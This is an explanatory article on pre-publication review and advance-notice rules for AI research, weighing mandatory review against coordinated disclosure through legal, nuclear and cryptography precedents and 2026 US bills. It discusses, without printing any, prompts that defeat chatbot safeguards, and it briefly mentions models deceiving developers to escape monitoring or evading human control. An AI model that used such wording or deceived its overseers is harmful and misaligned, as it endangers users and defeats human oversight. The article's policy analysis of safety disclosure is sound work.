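# Pre-publication review and advance notice rules for AI research, and their effects on safety disclosure

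## What review and notice rules are, and which exist for AI research today

A pre-publication review rule requires someone other than the author to examine a work before it is published, and allows them to block or change it. An advance notice rule requires the author to tell an authority or an affected party before publishing, but not to get permission. Governments have used such rules for nuclear physics, encryption software and the memoirs of intelligence officers. Some lawyers and policy researchers now discuss applying them to artificial intelligence (AI) research, meaning papers, written findings and the accompanying code.

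Such rules would be hard to apply to AI research because researchers publish quickly and with few checks. Those at companies and universities commonly post a paper online as soon as they finish it, before any journal or conference reviews it. An employer may want to read the draft first, but public authorities normally play no part. People who want to change this worry that some results would help attackers or rival states more than anyone else.

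### The range of rules

If a researcher finds a prompt that makes a commercial chatbot give instructions it normally refuses to give, six kinds of rule could apply to the resulting paper. The table lists them from mildest to strictest.

| Rule | Who acts, and when | If the author ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting after publication | The author files a report with an authority within a set time after the paper appears | A penalty for the missing report, such as a fine or the loss of a grant. The paper stays public |
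| Notice at publication | The author sends a copy to the authority or the affected company on the day the paper appears | A penalty for the missing notice. The paper stays public |
| Notice with a waiting period | The author gives notice, then waits a fixed time before publishing, while the recipient repairs the flaw or prepares for the news | A penalty for publishing early, although nobody had the power to refuse |
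| Review with advice only | The author submits a draft. A reviewer recommends changes, and the author decides whether to make them | A penalty for failing to submit. Rejecting the advice costs nothing in law |
| Review with a veto | The author submits a draft. A reviewer approves it, demands changes or refuses | Publishing without approval is itself the breach, even if the contents are harmless |
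| Research classification | A government agency, or the statute itself, makes a category of findings secret. The author need not have submitted anything | Publication is an offence, and sharing the finding privately may be one too |

A legislature could set the penalties in the upper rows anywhere from trivial to ruinous. The main difference among the rules is whether a reviewer can only advise or can also veto, because a veto makes publication depend on another person's judgment. An author who complies with any of the four milder rules can still publish, at worst late and against somebody's recommendation.

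Most of these rules have counterparts outside AI. In software security, the waiting period is called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw first tells those who can fix it, then publishes after an agreed time. This practice rests mostly on custom and contract, not law. The best-known case of advisory review is from biology. In 2011 a US advisory board on biosecurity asked two journals to leave out details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The board could not compel them, and the journals printed both papers in full the next year, after the board had reconsidered revised versions. Review with a veto applies to former US national security officials who write books. According to Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, this process has led to years of disputes over delays, even though it is narrow.

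Research classification differs in that it applies to the information itself, not to the act of submitting a draft. The fullest legal discussion of it for AI is *Governing AI R&D* (2025), by Alex Mark of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Governing AI R&D* describes a scheme in which Congress would let certain agencies classify kinds of AI research, including research done outside government. Publishing that research would carry consequences similar to those for publishing other classified information. The paper's precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, the US statute that treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone produces it ("born secret"), even if that person is a physicist with no government contract or security clearance.

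### Why safety findings are a hard case

Safety disclosure means reporting a flaw, danger or failure of an AI system or its safeguards to the public or to those who can act on it. Much of it is dual-use research, meaning that its results can be used for both protection and attack. The chatbot paper shows why the two uses are hard to separate.

Such a paper might report that the safeguard fails, how often it fails and on which products, what wording defeats it, and why that wording works. The company that built the chatbot needs the wording to reproduce the fault, and its competitors need it to check whether their own products share the weakness. The wording is also all an attacker needs. A hospital deciding whether to let patients use the chatbot can manage with the failure rate.

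Removing the wording is sometimes a reasonable compromise, but it prevents other researchers from checking the claim, and a skilled reader may be able to reconstruct the wording from the explanation. Private notice to the affected company is also limited, because the author cannot list in advance everyone who runs a similar system. The cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed around the start of December 2026 raise the same problem on a larger scale.

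Mark and Scher are concerned chiefly with findings that make AI systems more powerful. They compare advances in algorithms to nuclear science, and computer chips to fissile material. A paper on how to defeat a safeguard doesn't report that kind of finding. But a study of why a model misbehaves can also help readers build a better one, so an agency that classified "methods of AI development" could unintentionally include a good deal of safety work.

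Arguments about these rules often use two legal terms, prior restraint and chilling effect. A prior restraint is a government measure that stops speech before it happens, whereas laws on defamation and fraud let people publish and hold them liable afterwards. A veto over papers would be a prior restraint, and so, in Mark and Scher's analysis, would research classification, which US courts would presume unconstitutional. A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or research because they fear penalties, delay or uncertainty. It is harder to observe than a restraint because a researcher who drops a project at the planning stage leaves no record, while a censor's refusal leaves a document that the author can take to court. Any of the six rules could have a chilling effect if its terms are vague enough.

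### Reviewing papers and reviewing models

Public debate about "pre-approval" in AI usually concerns models, the trained software systems that companies sell or give away. Reviewing a model before release means running it, measuring what it can do and deciding whether the developer may offer it to customers. Reviewing a paper means reading it and judging what others could do with the knowledge. Model review would affect a few very large firms, while paper review would affect anyone who writes a paper, including students. A company can usually switch off a model that it hosts on its own computers, but nobody can recall a paper that people have read. Mark and Scher treat the two kinds of review as separate tools, and expect restrictions on model release to fare much better in US courts than restrictions on research.

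The events of 2026 have so far concerned models. In May the White House discussed reviewing advanced models before release, after Anthropic had built Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an executive order that would require advanced systems to be "proven safe" before release, and he compared the idea to drug approval. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, later softened this, saying the goal was to support innovation rather than bureaucracy. Castro, who recounts both remarks, opposes pre-approval, arguing in part that models are closer to speech than to pharmaceuticals. The New York Times reported in the same period that the plan would give the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director first access to new models, as Loesel (2026)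 recounts in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, directs agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. It also states that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance for the "development, publication, release, or distribution of new AI models". "Publication" here refers to models, and the order neither restricts nor protects research papers. Officials finished the framework in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). An accord that the heads of the leading AI companies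 signed with the president in September is also voluntary and deals largely with audits, as AP reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

Congress is considering stricter proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 4, 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

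- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues consider that this would in effect formalise what the administration already does, which suggests that the "voluntary" arrangement is firmer in practice than on paper.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally.
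- The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has revised, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

A fourth bill, the American AI Security Act, would give the NSA 30 days to evaluate a model, with one possible 30-day extension, and would permit deployment if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This default would limit how long a slow reviewer could delay deployment, and a rule on reviewing papers could include the same default.

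None of the four bills appears to cover papers. The evidence is best for the FRONTIER Act, because the July text is public. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, and defines "deploy" as making such a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Posting a paper does not meet that definition. The bill favors disclosure, since it would require large developers to publish their frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. The November revision is less certain, because Trahan had released a section-by-section summary but no bill text by November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The conclusion about the other three bills rests on published accounts,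 all of which describe duties on developers concerning their models.

Some provisions would still affect research indirectly. The SAFE AI Act would let the regulator require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, which would restrict how a company does its research but not what it may publish. The July text of the FRONTIER Act excludes the risk from information a model outputs if people can already find that information in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. Publishing a paper could therefore change which outputs count as dangerous.

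The incident-reporting provisions leave out some results of deliberate tests. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but not deception that an evaluation was designed to elicit. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security Department order shutdowns, similarly excludes events that occur during red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system fail. Researchers make many of their safety findings in deliberate tests, so a duty to report incidents would often not cover the results that a rule on papers would address.

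### The law in force in December 2026

As of December 5, 2026, no AI law in force in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or China appears to generally require an author to obtain clearance or give notice before publishing an unclassified, privately funded AI paper. This conclusion is firmest for the US and provisional for the other three, because it is based on what the AI rules cover and not on a full search of each jurisdiction's secrecy, export and contract law.

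The US Congress had passed no federal framework for AI by the summer of 2026, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*, and the bills described above were still pending in December. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, which require companies to disclose more. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as centring on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

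The EU's AI Act places duties mainly on those who supply or use AI systems and models, and it exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The UK has relied mostly on its existing regulators and has no general AI statute requiring papers to be cleared before publication.

China requires security assessments and registration for generative AI services before they open to the public. Loesel, who argues against importing the practice, writes that registration began as a light requirement and became licensing once officials started withholding approval. This suggests that a notice rule can become a veto without a change in name. The requirement applies to services, not papers, but China is still the least certain case of the four because its state-secrets law requires state bodies and certain other organisations to screen information before they release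 it. It is unclear how far that duty extends to a private company's research.

The qualifiers "unclassified" and "privately funded" matter in all four places, because a researcher who holds a security clearance or works under a government contract may well have agreed to review. Export controls can also apply to technical information, although the US rules do not require a license for openly publishable research.

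Any general rule on AI papers would therefore be new, and people take three positions on whether to make one. Supporters of mandatory review think some findings are so dangerous that a public authority should be able to block their publication. Others would require only advance notice, with or without a waiting period, so that those at risk can prepare but the author still decides whether to publish. A third group opposes both and would leave the decision to researchers and their institutions. The three groups disagree about what courts and regulators will accept, given how they have treated review and notice rules for other kinds of speech; whether delay prevents harm when a second group may reach the same result independently; and whether the rules would deter people from publishing the safety findings needed for repairs.

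## The case for mandatory review of dangerous findings

Supporters of mandatory review argue that researchers benefit from publishing dangerous findings while other people bear the harm. If a paper on defeating a safeguard helps someone attack a hospital, the author gains a publication, while the patients suffer harm that withdrawing the paper cannot undo. Credit usually goes to whoever publishes first, so a researcher who spends six months weighing the risks may lose it to a rival. Punishment afterwards does little to change these incentives, because the damage can far exceed what a researcher could pay in compensation, and because it is hard to prove which paper an attacker learned from. Supporters conclude that someone with no stake in the publication should read the draft first and have the power to block it.

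A further argument applies even to researchers who care only about the public good.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider cases in which any one member of a group can take an action that affects everybody. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Most of the team think publication is too risky, but one member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. Although nobody in the example is selfish, the decision falls to the person with the most favourable view of publishing, who is also the person most likely to have overestimated its value. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions,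 where the highest bidder tends to have overvalued the goods.

Suppose a finding is too harmful to publish, and each group holding it has a chance *p* of wrongly judging it safe. If *N* groups judge independently, the chance that they all hold back is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, so the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. With 20 groups and a 5% chance of error in each, that is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%.

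| Groups holding the finding | Chance that at least one publishes, if each errs 5% of the time | The same, if each errs 2.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 12% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% |
| 50 | 92% | 72% |

Halving each group's error rate from 5% to 2.5%, which would take a lot of training and goodwill, still leaves a 40% chance that at least one of 20 groups publishes. A single reviewer no wiser than the researchers, with the same 5% error rate, would let the finding through at most 5% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately arbitrary rule that only the tallest person able to act may decide. In their model, even that rule removes the group's bias towards acting. The case for review therefore depends on replacing 20 separate decisions with one, and doesn't require officials to understand AI better than researchers do.

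The 64% figure depends on the groups making their mistakes independently. Researchers read the same guidelines and talk to one another, so their errors overlap. If they all made exactly the same error, the chance would fall to 5%. In real cases, it lies somewhere between 5% and 64%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" rather than a statute. Under this principle, people in this position become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. A researcher can do this without consulting anyone, by publishing only if the benefits look clearly larger than the risks. The essay *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse depends on how decision-makers reason and so doesn't afflict every group. Groups can also take a vote or defer to an institution. In 1974 American microbiologists paused work on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety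 together, and the pause held until the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975. In the early 2000s a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for material that was especially easy to misuse.

All of these remedies are voluntary. Supporters of a mandatory rule can argue that a voluntary norm has the same problem it is meant to solve, since one group that ignores it is enough to defeat it. This argument is good within a single country but weaker across borders because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, deferring to national law only moves the problem from research groups to countries, and the most permissive country then decides for the rest. If five countries each had a reviewer with a 5% error rate, a harmful finding known to researchers in all five could still be published up to 23% of the time.

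### What supporters propose

Few published proposals would create a reviewer specifically for AI papers. The closest ones come mostly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers want to stop people from finding and spreading better ways of building AI. They think superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task) could cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like today's methods.

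Mark and Scher state that they do not specifically endorse making their classification scheme the top priority. They use it as an example of a policy that could survive in court if Congress drafted it carefully. No US agency now has the power to classify private AI research, so Congress would have to grant it explicitly. They would also have Congress exempt the agency from much of the ordinary rulemaking procedure, which they consider too slow for the field. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), a summary on MIRI's website, describes the analysis as a starting point for later work.

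Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list the tools that governments would need for a coordinated halt. Most concern computer chips, but one group concerns research. Authorities would define and ban particular lines of work on algorithms, monitor researchers' computers, and track where key researchers work. A separate measure would keep algorithmic insights from spreading. Barnett and colleagues rate the ban as needing significant effort before it could be put into practice, and they acknowledge that the measures as a whole would greatly expand governmental authority. They do not include a body to review manuscripts, because a ban on the research would leave few to review.

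The fullest defence of such a ban is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that a published algorithm is dangerous because it lets people get round limits on hardware, which are the only limits that inspectors can easily check. Their draft treaty would prohibit training runs (the computation that produces a model) above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. But better algorithms have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would need fewer than 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without being monitored. A single discovery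 can save even more, and they cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed 7.2-fold by itself.

This reasoning supports restricting a narrow class of findings. Scher and colleagues say they want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible, though they expect them to be "somewhat broad within AI". The reasoning applies much less to a paper on how a chatbot's safeguard fails, because such a paper doesn't reduce the amount of computation anyone needs.

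The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, shares much of MIRI's worry but recommends almost the opposite treatment of research. Its widely discussed plan from July 2026 proposed slowing development so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would force AI companies to be more transparent. A supplement, *AI 2040 transparency plan*, recommends "total research transparency". Nearly all AI research, including algorithms and code, would be made public immediately, while trained models and some data would stay locked in data centres. The US and China would see all the research and agree on which of it to ban, which would slow progress.

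The supplement compares this with stricter arrangements and gives rough guesses, by people who say they are not security experts, of how much algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders. The guesses are 67% under total transparency, 47% if auditors released only redacted reports, and 14% if researchers had to live inside a sealed site. A supporter of secrecy could find the fall from 67% to 14% encouraging, but the AI Futures Project considers secret projects a smaller danger than bad regulation, and expects regulation to be better when outside experts can examine the evidence.

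The most direct call for limits on publication came in the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. One commenter wanted to slow the field by confining advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances, with criminal penalties for passing it on, and cited long-standing US controls on radar and nuclear information. The commenter's main evidence was that AI has advanced because people gave discoveries away, as Google did with the transformer, which OpenAI and Anthropic then built on. One of the plan's authors replied that such limits would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, but was open to them if there was political will and a way to reduce that harm. Another participant asked what would happen once only the American and Chinese governments had a powerful algorithm, since each could run it without the other's knowledge. The first commenter accepted that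 this would still be very bad news and defended secrecy mainly as a way to gain time.

### The nuclear precedent

Almost everyone who argues for secrecy in AI research mentions nuclear physics. In early 1940 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, and several colleagues held back papers that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. Enrico Fermi later remarked that physicists, not generals or security officers, had invented the practice.

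The best-known of the withheld results concerned graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them, and the main candidates were graphite and heavy water. At Columbia University, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found in April 1940 that carbon absorbed very few neutrons, which made graphite promising, but they did not publish the result. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured much higher absorption in Heidelberg and concluded that graphite would not work. The German programme came to depend on heavy water from Norway, a supply that Allied bombing and commando raids repeatedly interrupted. *Piles of piles* (2020) says Bothe's experiment had "profound consequences". In a history of classification that Mark and Scher quote, Arvin Quist suggests that the German effort might have gone very differently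 had its scientists learned of the American result.

If that is right, one unpublished paper may have helped keep Nazi Germany from building a reactor. But Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, re-examined the German reports and found a different explanation. The graphite Bothe tested really was unsuitable. By their corrected figures, it contained two to five times as much boron, a strong neutron absorber, as the American graphites Fermi's group considered. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, reported the boron within months. When the German army reviewed the programme in February 1942, it knew about the impurities but judged purer graphite practically impossible to make, at a time when steelmakers were short of the coke from which graphite is made. The Americans succeeded largely because they found an unusually clean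 petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. Even Fermi's encouraging 1940 figure probably came from experimental error.

Publication might have alerted German physicists to the impurities about a year before Hanle did, but it would not have given them clean coke. Park and colleagues remove the most quoted evidence that the secrecy changed the outcome, though they don't show that it was useless.

The episode was also voluntary, and it worked among a small number of physicists who mostly knew one another and feared the same enemy. Even then it was fragile. Bostrom and colleagues recount that Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, saw in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction and decided to tell nobody. They write that he changed his mind when war broke out and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. Supporters of a mandatory rule can fairly say that thousands of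 AI researchers in competing companies are less likely to keep silent together than a few dozen refugees and their friends.

Voluntary silence is still possible when only a few organisations hold a finding. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic said they had told the US government about weaknesses they had found in widely used cryptography, had consulted it closely on what to disclose, and would not publish their methods. But the government's power had limits. The National Security Agency reportedly asked both companies to suspend the research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), and they appear to have continued.

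Congress made nuclear secrecy compulsory in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under the act, "restricted data" is secret from the moment it is created. The category now covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. A 1954 revision loosened the system to encourage civilian nuclear power. It let industry see restricted data and allowed declassification where release posed no "undue risk", an easier test than the one it replaced. A court has used the act to stop a magazine from publishing only once, in *United States v. Progressive* (1979).

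Mark and Scher suggest that the act may have helped to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, since nine countries have them and no private group is publicly known to. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to secrecy, because the basic physics was public before the war and most would-be bomb builders lack plutonium or enriched uranium. Mark and Scher acknowledge that AI has no equally scarce ingredient. This makes the information more important to protect, because no comparable shortage would stop an attacker who had it, but also much harder to protect, because anyone with a computer can use it and pass it on. It is also harder to define what a law on AI would cover. Physicists can usually tell whether a calculation is about bomb design, whereas a new training method may be as useful for a medical model as for a dangerous one.

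The nuclear example therefore shows that a democracy can maintain a legal category of secret research for 80 years and adjust it as civilian uses appear. It is weak evidence that such a law would contain AI research whose foundations are already published.

### When the reviewer is wrong

An obvious objection to the argument from the unilateralist's curse is that reviewers also make mistakes, and their mistakes bind everyone. If one of 20 groups with a useful finding is too timid to publish it, another will, but a reviewer who is too timid can stop all 20 from publishing. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that their tallest-person rule does not protect against that person's biases or errors. They also describe a mirror image of the curse, in which any one member of a group can block something the others rightly want.

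Whether review does more good than harm depends on how damaging the harmful papers are and how many groups hold each finding. Suppose that one finding in 100 is harmful, that 20 groups hold each finding, and that each group and the reviewer independently misjudge 5% of findings. Review cuts the chance that a harmful finding is published from 64% to about 3%, because a group and the reviewer must now both be wrong. It also blocks 5% of the 99 good findings. Review is then worthwhile only if the average harmful paper does at least eight times as much damage as the average good paper brings in benefit. If only one group holds each finding, that ratio rises to 99. Instructions for causing a pandemic would easily exceed both thresholds, but a prompt that gets past one company's chatbot safeguards probably would not reach the second.

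Supporters argue that a panel errs less often than one person. If three independent reviewers each err 5% of the time and decide by majority vote, the panel is wrong only about 0.7% of the time. If each reviewer had a veto, however, they would block about 14% of good findings. Voting also reduces only random mistakes, not a bias that all the reviewers share. Every member of the panel has the same reason to refuse, because an official who approves a paper that leads to a disaster will be blamed for it, while few people ever hear of a useful paper that an official refused.

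The other reply is that publication, unlike a refusal, cannot be reversed. This is true, and it is probably the best argument for a veto over findings that could cause a catastrophe. It is weaker for safety disclosure, because a flaw that nobody hears about stays unrepaired, and whoever finds it next may exploit it. Mistaken refusals are also hard to discover, because the people who could show that the paper was harmless or badly needed are not allowed to read it. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* raises a related problem about who would advise the reviewers. If only a few officials may see the latest research, the only technical experts they can consult about it work for the companies they regulate.

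Another objection is historical. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access to it presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues raise the case themselves and concede that it is not at all clear that following their principle in the past would have left the world better off, a concession that the essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes. They answer that people remember the defiant acts that turned out well and forget the others. They add that earlier scholars were so deferential that they benefited from a push towards independence, which may no longer be true of scientists.

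They also suggest that Ellsberg's leak might have passed a vote that included outsiders. This is hard to apply to a review of AI findings. The people who first learn of a safety failure often work for the company responsible for it, much as the people who could read the Pentagon Papers worked for or with the government the papers embarrassed. A fair vote would have to include the customers and members of the public who bear the risk, but they cannot vote on a paper the rule prevents them from seeing.

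## The case for advance notice without a veto, and its test in cryptography

People who favour advance notice without a veto accept that some harmful papers will be published. In return, an over-cautious official cannot block a warning, and the people who can fix a flaw hear about it before attackers do.

The case for advance notice depends on someone being able to use the time before publication. A company may be able to strengthen a chatbot's safeguard in a few weeks, so notice is useful. Notice helps much less when a paper shows a cheaper way to train a model, because there is nothing to repair.

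### How coordinated disclosure works

People who look for flaws in software have given this kind of notice for decades. Practice varies, but it usually goes as follows.

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to whoever maintains the software, with enough detail for them to reproduce it.
2. The maintainer acknowledges the report, usually within days, and checks whether the flaw is real and how serious it is. If nobody answers, or if the flaw affects many companies at once, the finder can ask a coordinator to contact them. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.
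3. The two sides agree on how long the repair should take, or the finder sets a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center normally allows 45.
4. The finder publishes when the time is up, even if the repair isn't ready.

The last step puts pressure on the maintainer. A company that knows a report will stay private can leave the flaw unrepaired for years, since repairs cost money and customers don't complain about flaws they don't know about. Most finders adjust the deadline to the circumstances. They may publish within days if attackers are already using the flaw, or allow a little longer if a repair is almost finished.

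Advance notice attracts little attention when the recipient is competent and willing to act on it. In October 2026, an AI scan found a bug that could crash Bitcoin Core, the main software behind Bitcoin. The software's developers confirmed the bug and released patches before anyone disclosed it publicly, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*.

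Advance notice would work well for a paper on defeating a chatbot's safeguard if only one company's product were at fault, but not if the same wording also defeated models that thousands of people have downloaded and nobody can update. It also matters who receives the notice. Most people who find a flaw report it to the maintainer, but a law can also require maintainers to tell the state, as China's does, and a state may prefer to use a flaw rather than see it fixed.

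### Extending the idea to dangerous capabilities

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) adapted the process to AI systems' capabilities rather than faults in their code. These capabilities include helping a novice make a biological weapon, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception.

In their scheme, a "finder" is anyone who discovers such an ability, whether a developer's employee or an independent researcher. The finder reports it to a coordinator, a US government office that Congress would designate. Some reports would be mandatory and others voluntary. The coordinator passes the noteworthy ones to "defenders", who include government agencies, AI companies and the firms that rent out computing power, to give them as much time as possible before the public learns of the ability.

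O'Brien and colleagues describe two hypothetical cases. In the first, a developer finds before release that its model is good at cyberattacks, and the government and the developer use that ability to find and fix vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, which is close to ordinary coordinated disclosure. In the second, improvements to an open-source biology tool make it noticeably easier to design pathogens. Defenders cannot patch human biology, so the report lets governments follow progress in the field and develop countermeasures gradually. Notice still helps in this case, but the benefit takes years, and it is hard to say when the waiting should end.

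The scheme also needs to define what companies should report. Many of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed complained independently that existing definitions were too vague. Under a vague definition, companies that fear penalties may report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while companies unsure whether the law protects them may report nothing.

O'Brien and colleagues are not proposing a veto, since they describe their structure as a minimum that leaves other ways of sharing information open. But none of their seven recommendations sets a date after which the finder may publish. If a coordinator can keep asking for more time and the finder depends on its goodwill, the finder may in effect need its permission to publish. A rule for research papers would need a fixed waiting period to prevent this.

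### The NSA and the cryptographers

American cryptographers tried something similar in the early 1980s, after several years of conflict with the NSA. The agency breaks other countries' codes and protects those of the United States, and until the 1970s few people outside it worked on cryptography.

In 1977 an NSA employee, writing from his home address, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that presenting certain cryptography papers at a symposium might violate arms export law. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, later denied that the agency was behind the letter. The symposium went ahead, but professors presented some of their graduate students' papers. According to Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, Stanford's lawyers had told one student that the university would pay to defend a faculty member but might not pay to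 defend him. In the same period the US Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, to keep his encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office withdrew the order after public protests.

Grants also caused a dispute. In December 1980 the National Science Foundation (NSF) approved one for Leonard Adleman, one of the three inventors of the RSA encryption system, on a new condition. He had to offer to show the NSF any result that might need classifying, and delay publication for up to 60 days while officials decided. This was a notice rule with a waiting period, although officials could end the wait by classifying the work. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected to the wording and negotiated a different version for Ronald Rivest, another of the inventors.

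At Inman's request, the American Council on Education convened a Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 to find a general solution. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) gives the fullest account of its work. The group first considered requiring every author to submit cryptography papers to the NSA. It rejected this partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed, and partly because they expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

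They settled on an arrangement in which the NSA invited authors to send it their manuscripts when submitting them to a journal. The agency could suggest changes, deletions or a delay, and would explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. This was a mild form of the advisory review described in the earlier table, because neither authors nor journals had to take part or accept the advice.

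Eight of the nine members agreed. Davida, the ninth, argued that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge about working systems, and that a voluntary scheme could lead to a compulsory one. The professional societies were lukewarm. The American Mathematical Society agreed to publicise the NSA's requests without endorsing them, and the Association for Computing Machinery encouraged authors to submit papers but did not check whether they did.

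Wallerstein reports that the NSA had handled about 46 papers by 1982 and thought two had implications for national security. Both cases ended to everyone's satisfaction. *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, which the mathematician Susan Landau wrote about two years after the study group reported, gives a total of 35 papers, with "minor changes" suggested in two. It isn't clear why the totals differ, but on either count the agency wanted changes in only about one paper in 20.

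Later writers disagree about whether the arrangement worked. Pierce calls it a failure and quotes a judgement that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) reports that it was still in effect, had led to few requests for changes, and apparently had no long-term chilling effect on academic research.

Pierce seems to judge participation too harshly. Wallerstein estimated that the field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, and the arrangement had run for less than two years, so 46 papers would be at least 23 percent of the total, and Landau's figure of 35 would be at least 17 percent. But the NSA wanted to see every paper, because it worried that an author might send a single "blockbuster" result straight to a journal, which no voluntary scheme could rule out. Pierce reports that the agency responded to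 poor cooperation by threatening to enforce restrictive laws, much as Davida had feared. The evidence that the scheme did not deter research is also weaker than the National Research Council's summary suggests. Landau thought it was too early to tell, and Pierce mentions a scientist who turned down an NSF grant for fear of NSA control.

Nobody seems to have formally ended the practice, and the reasons it faded are poorly documented. The most likely reason is that cryptography outgrew it. Wallerstein had warned that the arrangement suited an unusual field, with a few dozen researchers who mostly knew one another, few troublesome papers, and a government agency that understood the subject. Companies and foreign universities later took up cryptography, and the internet made it easy to publish without a journal. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on fast encryption software by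 Ralph Merkle, one of its researchers. Xerox complied, but a copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online. Export rules remained a threat to people who published encryption code until the mathematician Daniel Bernstein and others challenged them in court.

### The findings of 2026

A new test involving the same agency and subject came in 2026, when AI models began to find weaknesses in cryptographic systems. In July, Anthropic reported that it had used its Claude Mythos Preview model to find an attack on HAWK, an experimental digital signature scheme. The next day, HAWK's designers withdrew it from consideration as a standard by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). No system in everyday use needed repair.

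Two further sets of findings became public knowledge within a week of each other, and people often confused them.

| | The lattice papers | The withheld findings |
|---|---|---|
| Who made them | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What they concern | The mathematics behind some "post-quantum" encryption, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers | Some of the cryptography that protects the internet now, but not NIST's post-quantum standards |
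| Who outside the companies saw them first | Several cryptographers and the US government | The US government |
| What the public can read | Four papers, since November 30 | Only that the weaknesses exist |
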